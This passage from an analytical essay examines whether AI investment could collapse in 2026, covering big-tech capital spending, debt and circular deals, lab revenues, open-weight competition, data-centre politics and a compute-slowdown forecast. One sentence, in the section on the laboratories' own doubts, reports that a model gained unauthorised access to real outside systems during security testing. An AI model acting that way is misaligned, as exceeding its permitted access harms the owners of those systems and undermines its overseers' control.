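Much of the money for data centres comes from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent over $210 billion on buildings, equipment and other lasting assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The table shows how their full-year 2026 spending plans changed during the year. Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon's total also includes warehouses.

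| Plan for 2026, in billions of dollars | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As of January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | Over 140 (estimate) | Over 640 |
| As of July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| As of October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

The field's dependence on four companies for funding resembles its old dependence on ARPA. The companies compete in the same markets, and many of the same investors own their shares. If one company's board decided that it had built too much, the others would come under pressure to explain why they were still building.

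But funding from four companies is safer than funding from one, and these four have profitable businesses outside AI. Amazon and Microsoft account for just over half of the planned total, so both would have to stop building completely to halve it. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* counts a halving of worldwide AI investment as a winter, and because other companies also invest, halving these four companies' spending would not be enough by itself.

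The October plans show no sign that the companies are pulling back. Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity, which suggests a shortage of capacity rather than a loss of interest. The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so their plans leave at most $205–225 billion for the last quarter, about as much as they spent in the third. Spending may stop growing for a quarter, but it would remain at a record level.

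The laboratories depend on the same few companies. According to Anthropic's prospectus, nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for customers (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

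### Borrowing and circular deals

A company that builds data centres out of its profits can wait a long time for them to pay off, but one that borrows must pay its lenders on fixed dates, whether or not customers have arrived.

The largest cloud companies now borrow heavily. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is around 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The cloud companies' total debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. Some of these commitments do not appear on their balance sheets, because a separate company borrows the money and the cloud company guarantees the debt or promises to lease the building.

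The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory. The laboratory uses the money to rent computers from a cloud company, which spends $6 billion of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker can now report $6 billion in sales and a stake in a growing customer, although nobody outside these three companies has paid for anything. If the laboratory fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and some of its orders at the same time, and the cloud company loses a customer.

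In the 1980s, Strategic Computing attracted venture capital to the companies it paid, so private investors were partly relying on DARPA. Circular financing creates a similar problem on a much larger scale. A single disappointment could affect all the sponsors, even if there seem to be many independent ones.

The weakest borrowers would probably get into trouble first. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, reached a record on 5 November. CoreWeave has no search engine or online shop to support it through a bad year.

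However, the Bank of England was warning about the stability of the financial system and did not predict the end of the boom. It expects AI companies to need even more financing in 2027, and it found that the autumn's losses had not spread far into other markets. The $305 billion is only about two-fifths of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026, and profits presumably pay for much of the rest. The two figures may not cover exactly the same firms, though.

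Investors still bought shares in a leading laboratory during the sell-off. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a record initial public offering in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

If a borrower went bankrupt, its data centres would still exist, and the lenders would want to rent them to someone, possibly at a lower price. A debt crisis would therefore do more to prevent new construction than to take away the computers that researchers already use.

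### What customers pay

Borrowing is dangerous only if revenue falls short of what lenders expected. The two leading laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, are in very different positions. The OpenAI figures below come from *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The last row follows from the others.

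| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | Nearly 50% | About 47% |
| Operating result | Loss of over $10.9 billion | Loss of $567 million |
| Operating result in the second quarter | Loss of $10.1 billion | Profit of $974 million |
| Costs for each dollar of revenue | About $2.09 | About $1.03 |

OpenAI is much more exposed, since it needs more than a dollar from investors for every dollar it gets from customers. It has also made its revenue harder to judge by reporting annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. But on these figures, its costs per dollar of revenue fell from roughly $2.50 to $2.09 in a single quarter.

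Anthropic published a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. The company's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash.

Anthropic's spending commitments are a more serious risk than its losses. It has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate, earning that much revenue would take about 13 years. If revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, it would take only two years, but growth had already slowed from 144 per cent the quarter before. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Together with the money from its share sale, that would cover only about a quarter of the commitments.

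Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus more favourably. He points out that Anthropic had spent very little of the money it had raised, and he expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. He also thinks the company will need more computing power than it has ordered, which is plausible because Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to renting extra computers at short notice, at significantly higher prices than in its long-term contracts. Anthropic lost money partly because demand exceeded its plans, a problem the expert-system companies did not have.

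Cloud companies also report strong demand, alongside very heavy spending (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*; Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). But cloud sales are not entirely independent evidence. When OpenAI pays a cloud company with investors' money, the payment counts as demand for AI even though no user has paid for it.

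Nvidia depends on all these buyers. Data centres supplied about 93 per cent of its $115.8 billion in revenue in the latest quarter, according to *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026). A fall in data-centre construction would hurt it more than almost any other large company.

A cut in spending might hurt AI research somewhat less because Nvidia has a lot of room to lower its prices. Its net income for the quarter was $65.3 billion, or 56 per cent of revenue. If its customers had 30 per cent less to spend and Nvidia lowered its prices by 30 per cent, they could buy as many chips as before, and Nvidia would still make over $30 billion a quarter. Buildings and electricity would not get cheaper in the same way, so lower chip prices would only partly offset the cut.

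### Models anyone can download

Cheap workstations ruined Symbolics without making Lisp programs any less useful. Today's closest equivalent is the open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers. A laboratory that charges for access to its model has to offer something better than the open-weight models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by taking an open model's score on an index of several tests and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete and puts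 the lag at about 4.4 months.

If open models lag by three months, a laboratory has little time to recover the cost of training. If it spends $3 billion on a model and customers switch as soon as an open model matches it, the laboratory must earn $1 billion a month above its running costs to break even. With a year's lead, it would need $250 million a month.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe investors' fear that models will become a commodity, which would be "disastrous for frontier lab margins". They think recent open models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. They also report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March.

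So far, too few customers have switched to stop the leading laboratories growing. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the quarter when Cloutier and colleagues were writing, and price cuts and discounts reduced it by only about $600 million. Customers seem willing to pay for the best model when a mistake is expensive or a task is long. Mozilla finds that either kind of model can do tasks of under eight hours, so the leading laboratories may increasingly have to earn their money from longer ones.

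If customers did switch, the laboratories that pay for the most expensive training would suffer most, along with their investors and lenders. Companies that use AI would benefit, and so would cloud companies, which can rent out computers for open models as easily as for closed ones. Amazon would be affected both ways, because it sells access to Anthropic's models and also released Ergo.

If selling models stopped being profitable, progress would suffer more than use. In the 1980s, the makers of general-purpose workstations had their own reasons to keep improving them, whether or not Symbolics survived. Open models also cost money to train, and it is less clear who would pay to make them better than the best closed models.

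Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) competes with Nvidia directly. A cheaper chip that did the same work could take customers from Nvidia, as Sun did from Symbolics, but it would help the laboratories, because their budgets would buy more compute. On 5 November, just after the midterm elections, Nvidia's shares fell 9 per cent and AMD's fell 17 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Investors apparently feared that all chipmakers would sell fewer chips, since AMD should have done better than Nvidia if they had expected Nvidia to lose customers to its rivals.

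### Voters, Congress and the laboratories' own doubts

That fear came from politics. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4 per cent on 5 November, after Democrats won the elections and voters in some places backed limits on data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS, quoted by Reuters, estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028.

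Like the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, limits on data centres would be a funding shock in the strict sense, because their supporters' reasons have little to do with how well the models work. They could also do much more damage, because officials could protect a project from the amendment by describing it differently, but could not disguise a data centre from its neighbours in the same way.

But losing 30 per cent of the additions would reduce total capacity by a smaller percentage. If the country has 100 units of capacity at the end of 2027 and companies plan to add 40 in 2028, the loss would leave 128 units instead of 140, or about 9 per cent less. Companies could also build in other states or abroad. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, and the president can veto its bills.

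The laboratories' employees could influence policy much as Lighthill did, by giving officials an expert reason to act. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reports that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Anthropic's prospectus gives some grounds for concern, disclosing that one of the company's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing.

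Lighthill thought general-purpose AI could do too little to deserve support, whereas these employees worry about what the models can do, but the financial result might be similar. A laboratory that cannot sell a model has still paid the full cost of training it. If several models in a row stayed unreleased, lenders would start asking how the laboratory planned to repay them.

Competition makes a voluntary pause unlikely. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is willing to slow its most advanced work only if the whole industry does the same. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company could also withhold its best model from customers and use it for research, so revenue could fall while progress continued, but only for as long as the company's savings or investors' funding lasted.

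### How much a slowdown would delay progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much progress would suffer if money ran short, which none of these exposures shows. It measures progress by the time horizon, a measure developed by METR. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months.

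They assume that the time horizon *Y* depends on the compute *C* used in training, multiplied by *A*, the efficiency of the algorithms:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*).

Algorithms improve when researchers run experiments, which also take compute, *E*. In the standard economic model of research that they use,

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*.

A larger *λ* means that experiments produce more progress, and a larger *β* means that new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. If *E* keeps growing at a steady rate, *A* eventually grows at *λ*/*β* times that rate. Compute therefore counts twice, once in training and once through better algorithms. If training and experiments grow together,

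growth rate of *Y* = *γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of compute,

where *γ* measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute alone.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, which gives 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.885. If compute grows fourfold every year, the horizon grows by a factor of 4^0.885, or about 3.4, and so doubles about every 6.8 months. This is close to the rate METR observed, so the estimates are consistent with past progress.

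Suppose a funding shock halves the exponential growth rate of compute, so that compute doubles every year instead of quadrupling. The horizon then doubles every 13.6 months. Mozilla gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's earlier models. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away. Reaching it would take about 26 months at the old rate and about 52 at the new one. The shock would delay models that can do a month's work by just over two years, even though compute kept growing and the method never reached a limit.

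The paper's own forecast is based on OpenAI's spending plans as of 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, models can complete one-month tasks at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger part of the remaining progress comes after the slowdown. By the same reasoning, a shock in 2027 would barely delay abilities that models have almost reached.

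A cut in construction also has a smaller effect than its size suggests, because existing data centres stay in use. Suppose developers have 100 units of compute and would normally add 60 in the next year. If they halve their construction budget, they add 30, and their compute still grows by 30 per cent. The formula measures growth in logarithms, so the rate falls from ln 1.6 to ln 1.3, or by about 44 per cent. A fall in investment large enough to count as a winter would therefore slow progress considerably in its first year but not stop it. If construction stayed at the lower level, progress would keep slowing, because the 30 units added each year would be a shrinking proportion of the total.

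### Doubts about the estimate

The evidence for a steady relationship between compute and the time horizon is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A straight line fitted well on a logarithmic scale, but the largest models did slightly worse than it predicted. If extra compute does bring smaller gains at larger scales, a slowdown would cause longer delays. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

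A more important doubt is about who does the research. The main model treats compute as the only input to better algorithms. Adding human researchers as a second input changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But the model also assumes that AI systems can't speed up their own development without extra compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once the horizon reached tens of hours, and companies to partly offset a compute shortage by investing more in algorithms.

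Opus 4.6 is already at about 12 hours, so models are probably close to that range or in it. A funding shock in the next few years could therefore come when AI is doing much more research, and the delay could be much shorter than Whitfill and colleagues forecast. But automated researchers would need compute for their experiments, so the shortage would still matter.

A shock could also change how laboratories divide their compute. A laboratory short of money would probably keep serving paying customers and cut its experiments first, so its research compute would shrink faster than its total compute. But if customers were leaving, some computers would be idle, and the laboratory could use them for research until its money ran out.

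Earlier researchers could sometimes continue promising work on very little money. As a doctoral student, James Baker developed the approach that eventually transformed speech recognition, but no doctoral student can afford to train a leading language model. A funding shock today would therefore slow the most advanced research more directly than DARPA's cuts did in the 1970s. It would also give researchers a strong reason to look for cheaper methods, and they would start with much more than their predecessors had. Even if every leading laboratory closed, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be available to anyone with the computers to run it.
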